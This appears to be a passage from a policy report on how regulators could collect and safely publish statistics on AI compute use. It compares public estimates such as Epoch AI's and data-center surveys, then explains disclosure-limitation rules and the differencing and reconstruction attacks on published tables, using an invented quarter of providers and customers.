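Form PF also shows that a regulator can exempt many small reporters and still collect most of the data. *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), a joint proposal by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives, would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. The agencies estimate that almost half of the advisers would no longer have to file, but that the form would still cover over 90% of the assets currently reported. Compute use in the invented quarter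 is similarly uneven. If only customers above 100 million GPU-hours had to report by name, the rule would cover three of the ten customers and 80% of use. Providers could report the other seven as a single total, much as Heim and Egan suggested for customers below their threshold.

A law requiring named reports doesn't guarantee that the reports will keep up with the industry. The SEC and CFTC adopted a major revision of Form PF in February 2024 and have postponed it several times. Their latest extension, *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), moved the compliance date to July 1, 2027. AI developers' methods and hardware change quickly, so a delay of more than three years could leave a compute form badly out of date.

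Form PF's approach to collecting data should transfer to AI compute fairly easily, because a regulator can read 15 filings as well as it can read thousands. Its approach to publishing data is less likely to transfer. Even liquidity funds, the rarest type of fund in the SEC's main table, numbered 73 in mid-2025, whereas Commerce expected at most 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal. The SEC can mask a few numbers and still publish a detailed picture of the industry, but most of the numbers in a table of AI developers may need masking.

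## What public estimates and data-center surveys already show

Researchers outside the industry already publish estimates of AI compute without seeing any provider's records. If those estimates are accurate enough for policy, collecting statistics from providers would add cost and some risk of exposing their data, with little benefit. The public estimates are fairly good on long-run growth and on who owns the chips, but poor on the number of large training runs. Governments have also started to survey data centers, but they mainly measure electricity and water use.

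### Counting large models from outside

Many of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In mid-2025 it listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. To find them, its researchers searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware to train at that scale, the highest scorers on benchmarks (standardized tests of AI models), and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

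Some developers publish a model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, which makes the calculation fairly direct. But only nine of the 33 models have estimates labeled "high-precision." Another 14 are labeled "low-precision" and ten are labeled "speculative." For eight of those ten, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives no figure.

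When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off the compute that would match the new model's score. To test the method, the researchers left out one known model at a time and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 could therefore easily fall below the EU threshold. The researchers did not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer a question, so a high score may owe less to training.

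They also found 22 models they believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. The count could therefore have been anywhere from 33 to 55, even among the models they examined. An agency publishing the midpoint, 44, might have been wrong by 25%, somewhat more than the 20% error a regulator could probably tolerate in a count of dozens.

The list puts only two models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 0.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below that level.

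Newer public figures probably miss the largest training runs. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also estimated that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Growth may have slowed sharply, but more likely, developers trained larger models and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their training compute.

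### Forecasts of how many models will pass the thresholds

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how many models would exceed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

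The second forecast starts with the largest training run of each year, whose size depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how much computing speed a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. The forecasters then assume that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, will follow roughly the pattern seen since 2010. They estimate how many notable models will appear each year and draw that many at random. "Notable" models include those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. The table gives the three scenarios. A model counts as near the largest run if it uses more than a tenth of that run's compute.

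| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The conservative scenario is probably already out of date. In it, investment levels off and the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, but Epoch AI already puts the capital cost of a single Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. That site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. By November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) had raised its figure for the largest known AI data center to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In principle, such a site could supply the 100 million GPU-hours for a 10^26-operation run in under three days.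 The median scenario assumes that training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, which is close to the latest estimate of five.

These checks support the inputs to the forecast but not the count itself. The forecast of thirty models by the start of 2027 may be right, but it would be hard to confirm because a public database includes only announced models. Announcements usually come some time after the training run, and a model that a developer keeps for its own use may never appear. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted substantial further training separately would get a higher number.

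The gap also widens as the leading models move further above a threshold. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 qualified as notable. If 10^25 becomes an ordinary amount of compute, public lists may also miss many models above it.

### Growth and the distribution of chips

Public estimates are much better for growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2020 (90% interval). That is precise enough for most long-term planning, although the range widens to between 16-fold and 36-fold over two years. But the interval describes average growth since 2020, so a regulator can't use it to determine whether growth sped up last quarter, the kind of change that would call for a prompt response.

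Chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest runs keep growing twice as fast as chip sales, leading developers will take up a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI expects this within a few years and thinks it could then slow the growth of training.

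Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so most AI compute probably goes elsewhere for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that H100-equivalents account for differences between chips by comparing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can theoretically do per second with the H100's figure. If they ran constantly, 16 million H100s would supply about 35 billion GPU-hours a quarter, so the invented quarter's total of one billion is small by comparison.

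Compute estimates are more precise for some developers than for others. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, at 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. Its estimate for Meta's main AI lab is 996,000, with a much wider range of 606,000 to 1.64 million. Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Google and Meta each own large numbers of chips, and outsiders do not know how either company divides them among its AI labs, cloud customers and other products.

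Epoch AI produces these ranges by simulation. For each developer, it assigns a range of possible values to each unknown quantity, samples from those values many times, and reports the middle 90% of the results. It acknowledges that this involves some guesswork. The estimates also combine research, training and inference, so even an exact figure for DeepMind would not show how much compute went into its largest model.

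Ownership is easier to track, since a few companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is harder to track in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for Chinese companies, so the figure is too low by an amount that can't be calculated from it.

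### The US survey of data centers

The closest thing to an official US count is a new survey of data-center energy use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, has struggled to get this information in the past. It once received only nine responses to a pilot survey of 50 data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

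In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three more pilots: one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in these places and planned to ask each one about at least one site. Companies in Texas and Washington state would fill in a web survey, while those in Northern Virginia and DC would give in-person interviews.

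On the same day, a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office urged EIA to require annual reports from data centers and cited the agency's existing legal authority to do so. EIA (2026) replied that the pilots had to be voluntary under the approval it was using, and that their results would not be official statistics. It planned a second round in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey. The pilots covered electricity use, on-site power generation, cooling and servers, but each company received only some of the questions.

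On November 27, 2026, the EIA published a proposal for its national survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarizes the notice. The form would go to every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, and the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. Each response would take just under nine hours to prepare, and together they would cost about $1.2 million. The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover 2026. Comments are due by January 26, 2027.

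The agency would publish the results only in aggregate, under the federal law on statistical confidentiality. It would collect data on energy use and on "energy-related physical and operational characteristics," but the notice does not list the questions, as Voltgrid News points out. The notice also does not specify whether companies would have to respond, although the agency had told Warren it intended to make the survey mandatory.

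Nothing in that description indicates that AI compute will be measured. The pilots' questions about servers come closest, but a national total would count servers with AI chips together with those used for ordinary web hosting and storage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026), published before the proposal, called for mandatory reports that separate electricity used for training from electricity used for inference. If the final form did this, regulators would come much closer to answering their questions about compute. However, operators that rent out their machines might find the split hard to report.

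Other agencies are starting to collect data on large electricity users. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, federal energy regulators have approved a plan for utilities to list customers that use at least 50 megawatts in a large-load register. The same report describes a bill, passed by Congress on December 1, that would have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its survey of the electricity industry. Energy regulators may therefore end up with records of individual large sites while the public sees only national totals.

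### The European database and the Texas survey

European Union Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database once a year. They report energy and water use, the share of renewable energy, waste heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Aggregates for each country and for the EU as a whole are public, but the regulation treats the figures for individual data centers as confidential.

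This confidentiality protects operators' commercial interests but prevents outsiders from checking the totals against what they know about particular sites. Member states are responsible for penalties, so data quality may depend on how seriously each country enforces the rules. The bigger limitation for AI policy is that the regulation requires operators to report servers' general computing capacity but not to separate training from other work, so a regulator could not use the database to count large training runs.

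The Public Utility Commission of Texas surveyed data-center companies about their water use, cooling systems and electricity demand. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports from a legislative hearing that fewer than a third replied. The commission received answers from 28 companies about 92 sites, some still in development. One legislator said the bad data made for a bad study.

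In a survey of compute, the response rate would matter less than who responded. Suppose only A, B and C answered a survey covering the invented quarter. The response rate would be 30%, about the same as in Texas, but the survey would capture 800 million of the 1,000 million GPU-hours. If everyone except A answered, the response rate would be 90%, but the survey would miss 40% of all use. A voluntary survey would also misstate growth whenever a large customer joined or dropped out. Since the largest companies have the most to hide, a voluntary survey would probably be worse than no survey for measuring quarterly change.

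Statisticians can often correct for missing answers by giving more weight to similar companies that did respond. This works when there are hundreds of mid-sized data centers, but not for A, because no other customer in the table resembles it.

### Why electricity is an imperfect measure of training

Even a complete survey of data-center electricity use would not show a regulator how much went to training. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a training run of 100 million GPU-hours uses about 140 gigawatt-hours. The data center's annual total would be the same whether it hosted six such runs or spent the whole year answering chatbot users' questions.

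The methods described earlier for detecting training from a building's power draw would not work on annual totals, which do not show the rapid changes those methods rely on. A large training run may also be spread across several data centers, each using an unremarkable amount of electricity.

The amount of computation per unit of electricity also keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the power needed for a given amount of training compute falls by roughly half each year. Part of this comes from longer training runs, which let a developer do the same work with fewer chips over more months. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. That leaves another factor of about 1.4 (2 ÷ 1.4) for better hardware and other savings. At that rate, a data center with constant electricity use would do about 40% more training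 computation each year, and a regulator who looked only at electricity use would miss the increase.

The trend toward longer training runs may not continue. Runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomical, and leading developers could reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need more chips, and therefore more power, to keep increasing compute at the same pace. A conversion from power to compute that was accurate in 2025 could be badly wrong by 2028.

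Inference is hard to measure from outside too. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that studies' estimates of the electricity used per query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. A regulator who estimated the electricity used for training by subtracting inference from the total would carry this twelvefold range into the result.

Electricity is more useful as a check. In the example above, a 100-megawatt data center could supply at most about 626 million H100-hours a year. If its operator reported a billion, the figure would be wrong. Underreporting is harder to prove, because an operator could attribute the remaining electricity to idle machines or non-AI work. Still, electricity meters are separate from billing records, so an operator hiding a large site would have to falsify both.

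### What provider counts would add

Counts from providers would mainly add unreleased training, such as abandoned runs and models built only for internal use, which public databases tend to miss. Providers bill for the chips a developer uses whether or not the developer announces a model. The counts could also be available within weeks of a quarter's end, without waiting for a model's release.

Providers could also improve the estimates for particular groups of users. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which know exactly how much they have rented out. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the agency would have to ask the parent companies how they divide their chips. A survey limited to rented capacity would not narrow the widest public ranges.

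Some of the regulator's other questions have no good public answer. Chip sales do not show how use divides between training and inference, and chip ownership does not show what share of an American cloud's compute foreign customers use. Provider records would allow a rough estimate of the split between training and inference and a reasonably good estimate of the foreign share, except for foreign customers who buy through American subsidiaries.

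Provider statistics would add much less to what is known about the growth of compute over several years. Public estimates already show that training compute is growing several-fold each year, and it is hard to think of a policy that depends on whether the true factor is 4.5 or 5.5. The case for collecting provider data therefore depends mostly on counts of large runs, sudden changes and the division of use.

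The data could be collected with a smaller survey than Form EIA-872, which would go to about 1,400 data centers. Five companies hold around 71% of the world's AI compute, so an agency could learn a great deal by surveying them, a few specialist cloud providers, and the developers that own their chips.

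## Whether tables about a few dominant firms can be published

A survey of so few companies would be cheap to run, but its results would be hard to publish. In a table about people, each person usually adds one to a count, and readers can rarely identify anyone from the counts. Business tables often add up amounts, such as sales or GPU-hours, and a few large companies, known to their competitors, may account for most of the total. Provider P's total, for example, is a close estimate of customer A's use.

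Statistical agencies have faced this problem for about a century. *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna, 2019) quotes a note from the first US census of retail and wholesale trade, in 1930. The Census Bureau normally published figures for an industry only if it had at least three establishments. It also withheld figures for some larger groups, because one establishment produced so much of the output that the total would have roughly revealed its operations.

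### Three tests for an unsafe total

The simplest test requires each total to have a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If a total has only two contributors, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. All three provider totals in the invented quarter pass this test, including P's.

Agencies therefore add a dominance rule. Under the (n,k) rule, an agency withholds a total if the n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it. Most agencies that published their settings looked only at the largest contributor (n = 1), with k between 50 and 80, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a guide for US agencies that has since become an online toolkit. With n = 1 and k = 60, an agency would withhold all three provider totals, since A accounts for 92% of P's, B for 72% of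 Q's and C for 68% of R's. With k = 75, it would withhold only P's.

The (n,k) rule does not measure how much a competitor could learn, so it is hard to know which setting is right. The p% rule starts from that question. Let x₁ be the largest contribution to a total T, x₂ the second largest, and r the sum of all the others. The second-largest contributor knows its own figure and can subtract it:

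T − x₂ = x₁ + r

To find x₁, it now has to guess r. The rule assumes that companies can already estimate one another's figures to within 100%, meaning that they know each figure is between zero and twice its true value. The guess at r is then off by at most r, and so is the resulting estimate of x₁. To prevent anyone from estimating x₁ to within p percent, the agency needs

r ≥ (p/100) × x₁

and withholds the total if r is smaller. It only has to test the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest, because no other contributor acting alone can make a more accurate estimate.

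In P's case, F subtracts its own 30 million from 434 million and learns that A and J together used 404 million. F knows only that J used between zero and 8 million (the true figure is 4 million), so it can infer that A used between 396 and 404 million, which is within 1% of the true figure of 400 million. The table below applies the rule to the whole quarter with p = 10. All amounts are in millions of GPU-hours.

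| Total | Largest | Second largest | All others (r) | 10% of largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 30 | 4 | 40 | Withhold |
| Q | 250 | 80 | 16 | 25 | Withhold |
| R | 150 | 50 | 20 | 15 | Publish |
| All | 400 | 250 | 350 | 40 | Publish |

D could use Q's total to estimate B's use to within about 6%, yet an (n,k) rule set at 75% would have let the agency publish that total. The committee preferred the p% rule partly because it protects companies more consistently. It also advised agencies to keep p secret, since a reader who knows p can sometimes work out a withheld figure.

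Companies in this industry watch one another closely, so they may be able to estimate each other's figures more accurately than to within the assumed 100%. A variant called the pq rule replaces the 100% with a smaller figure, q. R's total then fails if E can estimate G's use to within less than 75%. The national total is much safer, since it fails only if B can estimate the combined use of the eight customers other than A and itself to within about 11%. The Energy Information Administration, which is now planning the national data-center survey, used a pq rule in 2005.

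Companies could also pool their figures. If E and G did, they could calculate C's use exactly from R's total. The national total would fail only if six of the nine customers other than A pooled theirs. A cloud provider can do something similar alone, because it knows what all its customers used. Provider Q could subtract its customers' 346 million from the national total, but the remainder would include 254 million used by customers of P and R other than A, so Q still could not estimate A's use closely.

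### How withheld rows protect each other

The agency would publish R's total and the national total, and withhold P's and Q's. Statisticians call the two withheld cells primary suppressions because each is unsafe to publish on its own. A reader can subtract R's 220 million from the national total and learn that P and Q together sold 780 million GPU-hours. Withholding both totals still protects each one, because this combined figure passes the p% rule. The five customers other than A and B account for 130 million of it, well above the required 40 million.

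If only P's total had failed, anyone could have recovered it by subtracting Q's and R's from the national total. The agency would then have had to withhold a second figure that was itself safe to publish, a step known as complementary suppression. According to McKenna, the Census Bureau's software originally tried to withhold as few cells as possible, and later versions tried to minimize the total value of the withheld cells instead. The later versions would choose R's total here, because it is smaller than Q's. Choosing which figure to withhold is easy to do by hand for three rows but difficult for large sets of overlapping tables, where readers may find less obvious ways to recover a withheld figure.

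Shared ownership can also remove the protection. Suppose A and B were subsidiaries of the same company. That company would account for 650 million of the 780 million, D would be the second-largest contributor, and everyone else would account for 50 million. The rule requires 65 million, so the combined figure would fail. For the 2017 Economic Census, the Census Bureau introduced software that combines withheld cells, adds up each company's contributions and applies the p% rule to the result.

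P can still work out Q's exact figure by subtracting its own total from 780 million. This matters if the agency has promised to protect providers as well as their customers. When the provider is the protected unit, each provider's row has only one contributor, so the agency would have to withhold all three rows.

The national total still passes, but by a smaller margin. P contributes the most, at 434 million, and Q is second at 346 million. The remaining 220 million, from R, exceeds the required 43 million. Because there are only three contributors, Q and R could calculate P's total exactly if they shared their figures. Antitrust law may discourage them from sharing, but the published total would still make the calculation possible. With only two providers, the agency could not publish even the national total.

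### Official statistics on concentrated industries

The Economic Census, which the US government conducts every five years, contains many tables about industries with a few large companies. The Census Bureau replaces unsafe amounts with the letter D, or sometimes with a range. It used the (n,k) rule until 2002, when it switched to the p% rule. It does not treat the number of establishments in a cell as confidential, so it publishes that number in every table, even where it withholds the amounts.

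AI compute statistics could follow the same practice for a plain count of customers, but a count of customers above a threshold is more revealing. If a table showed that P had exactly one customer above 100 million GPU-hours, anyone familiar with the industry would conclude that it was A, and so learn that A used more than that amount.

Mineral statistics show how little an agency can publish when an industry has only one producer. The United States has one commercial-scale lithium operation, in Nevada. *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), a summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives exact figures for imports and exports but withholds domestic production for every year from 2021 to 2025. Its world production total excludes the United States, so readers cannot find the missing number by subtraction. Third Way's *US Import Dependency and China's Share* marks USGS data as withheld for at least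 six other minerals, including tungsten and antimony.

The lithium summary is still useful. It puts net imports at "more than 50%" of consumption. Net imports were 1,800 tons in 2025, so if stocks changed little, domestic production was less than about 1,800 tons. The USGS also reported that US production had risen, but not by how much. A regulator could similarly publish only whether a provider's GPU-hours rose or fell, though readers could not then tell a 5% increase from a doubling.

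Some companies have already made their figures public, and an agency gains little by withholding a total to protect those figures. The USGS uses quarterly and annual data from the mining company Freeport-McMoRan to help produce its monthly figures for molybdenum, a metal used in steel. OpenAI has also disclosed that its data-center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI.

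Agencies can also ask a dominant company for permission to publish. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology found that several did so, including the Census Bureau and the Energy Information Administration. In the invented quarter, permission from A and B would be enough to publish all three provider totals if the agency was protecting only customers. Once A consented, the agency would next have to protect F from A. J's 4 million GPU-hours would be enough, since the rule requires 3 million. But if A also announced its own exact figure, J could subtract A's use and its own from P's total and learn exactly how much F had used.

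### How concentrated AI compute is

The real market is less concentrated, at least worldwide, than the one in the example, where A accounts for 40% of all use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

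Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 25% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 5 million H100 chips. If owners are the protected unit, the p% rule at p = 10 would require companies other than the two largest owners to hold at least about 2.5% of the total. Companies outside the top five hold 29%, so a world total would pass easily.

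Even a total for only the five leading developers would pass the rule. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The figures for Meta's main AI lab and SpaceXAI, given earlier, are smaller. If DeepMind subtracted its own compute from the total, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI would account for 2.8 million of the remainder, well above the 174,000 the rule requires.

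DeepMind could estimate its rivals' compute much better than the p% rule assumes, because it can read Epoch AI's estimates. If the errors in those estimates are independent, DeepMind could estimate the three smaller developers' combined compute to within about 25%, and then use the official total to estimate OpenAI's to within about 40%. But Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is already within about 27% of its central estimate, so the official total would help DeepMind only a little.

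Individual cloud providers vary more. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that the largest customer accounted for 30% of CoreWeave's revenue and 33% of Nebius's in the quarter ending in September 2026. CoreWeave's second-largest customer therefore accounted for at most 30%, leaving at least 40% for the others. If GPU-hours follow a similar pattern, both providers' totals would pass the p% rule with customers as the protected unit.

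The two companies' filings identify customers by letter rather than name, which protects a customer only as long as nobody can guess who it is. An investor can multiply CoreWeave's revenue by 30% to estimate how much its largest customer spent, which is the kind of figure a dominance rule is meant to hide.

Other totals would fail a disclosure check immediately because they cover only one firm. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A published total of GPU-hours rented at that site would therefore reveal how many Anthropic rented there.

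Providers already publish a good deal about their size. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These shares cover all cloud services, so they do not show how many GPU-hours each company sold. Still, a provider would find it hard to argue that its approximate size is a secret.

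Whether a national total can be safely published depends on the country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A US total would probably be safe to publish for the same reasons as a world total. A smaller country with a single large AI data center could not safely publish a national total unless the operator agreed.

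### Annual, delayed and less detailed figures

Publishing once a year would not make P's total safe. If every customer's use stayed the same, A would have used 1,600 million GPU-hours over four quarters and J 16 million, while the rule would require 160 million. Annual figures help meet the rule only when different customers dominate in different quarters. However, they make it harder to tell when a customer did a large training run, which may matter more to the customer than its yearly total.

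Delay makes no difference to the p% rule either, since A's share of a total doesn't change as the total ages, but it does make the information less valuable to competitors. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that available computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a two-year-old total would be about a tenth of the current one. Individual companies can change even faster. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A delay long enough to protect a company like this would also make the statistics much less useful to anyone following the industry.

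Coarser figures can help, but only if they are very coarse. If the agency rounds P's total to the nearest 50 million and publishes 450 million, the true total must be between 425 and 475 million. F can then work out that A used at least 387 million, only 3% below its true figure. A range of 100 to 500 million would be safe, even if the table also included R's total and the national total. But all three providers fall within this range, so readers could not tell which was largest.

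Grouping customers by size works much better than listing providers. The agency could publish the following table without customer or provider names.

| Customer size | Customers | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 million GPU-hours | 3 | 800 |
| Below 100 million GPU-hours | 7 | 200 |
| All | 10 | 1,000 |

Both groups pass the p% rule at p = 10, whether the agency protects customers or providers. A third group for customers below 10 million would fail, because it would contain only I and J, and each could calculate the other's use.

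The boundary between the groups also helps B estimate A's use. B can subtract its own 250 million from the upper group's 800 million to find that A and C together used 550 million. B also knows that C used at least 100 million, because that is the minimum for the upper group. A therefore used at most 450 million, which is 12.5% above the true figure. The table still narrowly meets a 10% standard, but B and C could calculate A's use exactly if they shared their figures.

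## Whether published tables can be undone by subtraction

The p% rule and similar tests check whether a single total is safe to publish. But readers can combine totals with each other and with outside information, so two totals that each pass may still be unsafe to publish together.

### Three attacks on the invented quarter

The simplest attack is to subtract one total from another that covers almost the same customers, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose an agency publishes the national total of 1,000 million GPU-hours, and another office publishes a total of 600 million for customers that used less than 300 million each. Both totals pass the p% rule at p = 10. In the second total, B is the largest customer at 250 million, C is next, and the other seven together used 200 million, far more than the required 25 million. But A is the only customer missing from the second total,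 so anyone can subtract 600 million from 1,000 million and learn that A used exactly 400 million.

The second table can group customers by something other than size. If only one customer were foreign, subtracting the total for American customers from the total for all customers would reveal that customer's compute use. An agency therefore has to check each new table against everything it has already published, and against other offices' tables on the same companies.

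A reader can also subtract a figure that the agency never published. If the agency withholds P's and Q's totals, readers still know that the two add up to 780 million GPU-hours. If Q later reports in its annual accounts that it sold 346 million that quarter, readers can work out that P sold 434 million. F can then estimate A's use to within 1%, just as if the agency had published P's total.

The third attack narrows a withheld figure to a range. Suppose the agency publishes R's total and the national total exactly, and rounds P's and Q's to the nearest 100 million, giving 400 and 300. A reader then knows three things, in millions of GPU-hours:

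P + Q = 780

350 ≤ P ≤ 450

250 ≤ Q ≤ 350

The maximums for P and Q add up to 800 million, but P and Q actually add up to 780 million, so neither can be more than 20 million below its maximum. P is therefore between 430 and 450 million, and Q is between 330 and 350 million. These ranges are 20 million wide, instead of the 100 million the agency intended. F, which knows its own use and can guess J's, can now put A between 392 and 420 million.

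With two unknowns, the attacker can do this by hand in a minute. For large tables, the attacker can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest and lowest values that satisfy a set of equations and limits.

### Recovering withheld employment figures

Economists have used linear programming for the harmless purpose of estimating figures withheld from County Business Patterns, a Census Bureau series on employment by county and industry. Isserman and Westervelt (2006) developed an early method for filling the gaps, when two-thirds of the employment figures were missing. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) filled the gaps for 1975 to 2016 in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*. The Bureau had withheld 55% to 70% of the most detailed county figures, depending on the year, but it gave a range for each, such as 0 to 19 employees.

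Their example from Autauga County, Alabama, shows how a withheld figure can be recovered. In 2010, the county had 33 employees in forestry and related industries, 27 of them in forestry and logging. The Bureau withheld the figure for the only other group, giving a range of 0 to 19. Subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. The Bureau had altered the two published figures by up to 2%, so the withheld figure must be between 4.7 and 7.3, which means it is 5, 6 or 7.

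Eckert and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the whole country. County figures have to add up to state figures, state figures to national ones, and figures for detailed industries to those for broader ones. Each year's data contained between 5 and 7 million figures, and a university computing cluster took about 20 minutes to find a set of values that satisfied all the constraints. If many sets satisfied them, the program selected the one closest to the midpoints of the published ranges.

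These estimates are much less accurate than the Autauga example suggests. Most of them are the midpoints, the program's default guess, which the constraints did not change. Eckert and colleagues warn that their figures may not match the true ones, and did not test them against confidential records. For most years, their county figures have a correlation above 99.5% with another research group's, but that group used the same kind of constraints, and the comparison includes figures the Bureau never withheld.

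*Measurement error in US regional economic data* (Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge, 2022) compared estimates of withheld figures with unsuppressed federal records. Errors in the estimates made statistical relationships look weaker than they were, by about 31% in data for a single period and 50% in data that followed places over time. Results based on the more detailed estimates were not generally reliable. So withholding protected most of the small cells fairly well, but it failed in cases like Autauga's, where only one part of a total was missing. That is much more likely to happen in a table with three providers, because it has few cells.

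In 2017 the Bureau stopped listing any combination of county and industry with fewer than three establishments. Readers can no longer tell whether a missing row was withheld or the industry doesn't exist in that county, and Eckert and colleagues could not apply their method directly to the new data. An agency publishing compute statistics could not copy this defense, because everyone would know that a provider as large as P existed.

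### When approximate answers reveal almost everything

The attacks described so far rely on exact totals. Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that enough approximate answers can also reveal almost an entire dataset. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the result in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* using a dataset of n people. The attacker knows everything about each person except one yes-or-no fact, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker asks how many people in various subsets have the disease, and each answer is off by at most e.

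Suppose first that the attacker gets answers for all 2ⁿ possible subsets. They can then write down any list of yeses and noes that fits every answer to within e, and the list will be wrong about at most 4e people. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the list is wrong about more than 4e people. More than 2e of the errors must then be in the same direction, for example people marked "no" who should be "yes".
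2. Take the subset made up of exactly those people. The true count for this subset is more than 2e higher than the count from the list.
3. The answer the attacker received for this subset is within e of the true count, and the list has to be within e of that answer. The two counts can therefore differ by at most 2e, which contradicts step 2.

If every answer is off by up to 5% of n, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the people right. But the number of questions this attack needs doubles with each additional person. Dinur and Nissim's second result shows that a number of randomly chosen subsets roughly proportional to n is enough, and that linear programming can find the list quickly, but the errors now have to be well below √n. In a dataset of a million people, the counts would have to be accurate to well within 1,000.

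The result holds only if the attacker knows enough about each person to tell who belongs to which subset. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy research, considers this an important limitation in practice. The subsets also have to overlap in sufficiently varied ways. Cohen and colleagues note that some common kinds of table meet this condition weakly or not at all, including histograms, which put each person in a single group, and counts of people above each of several thresholds.

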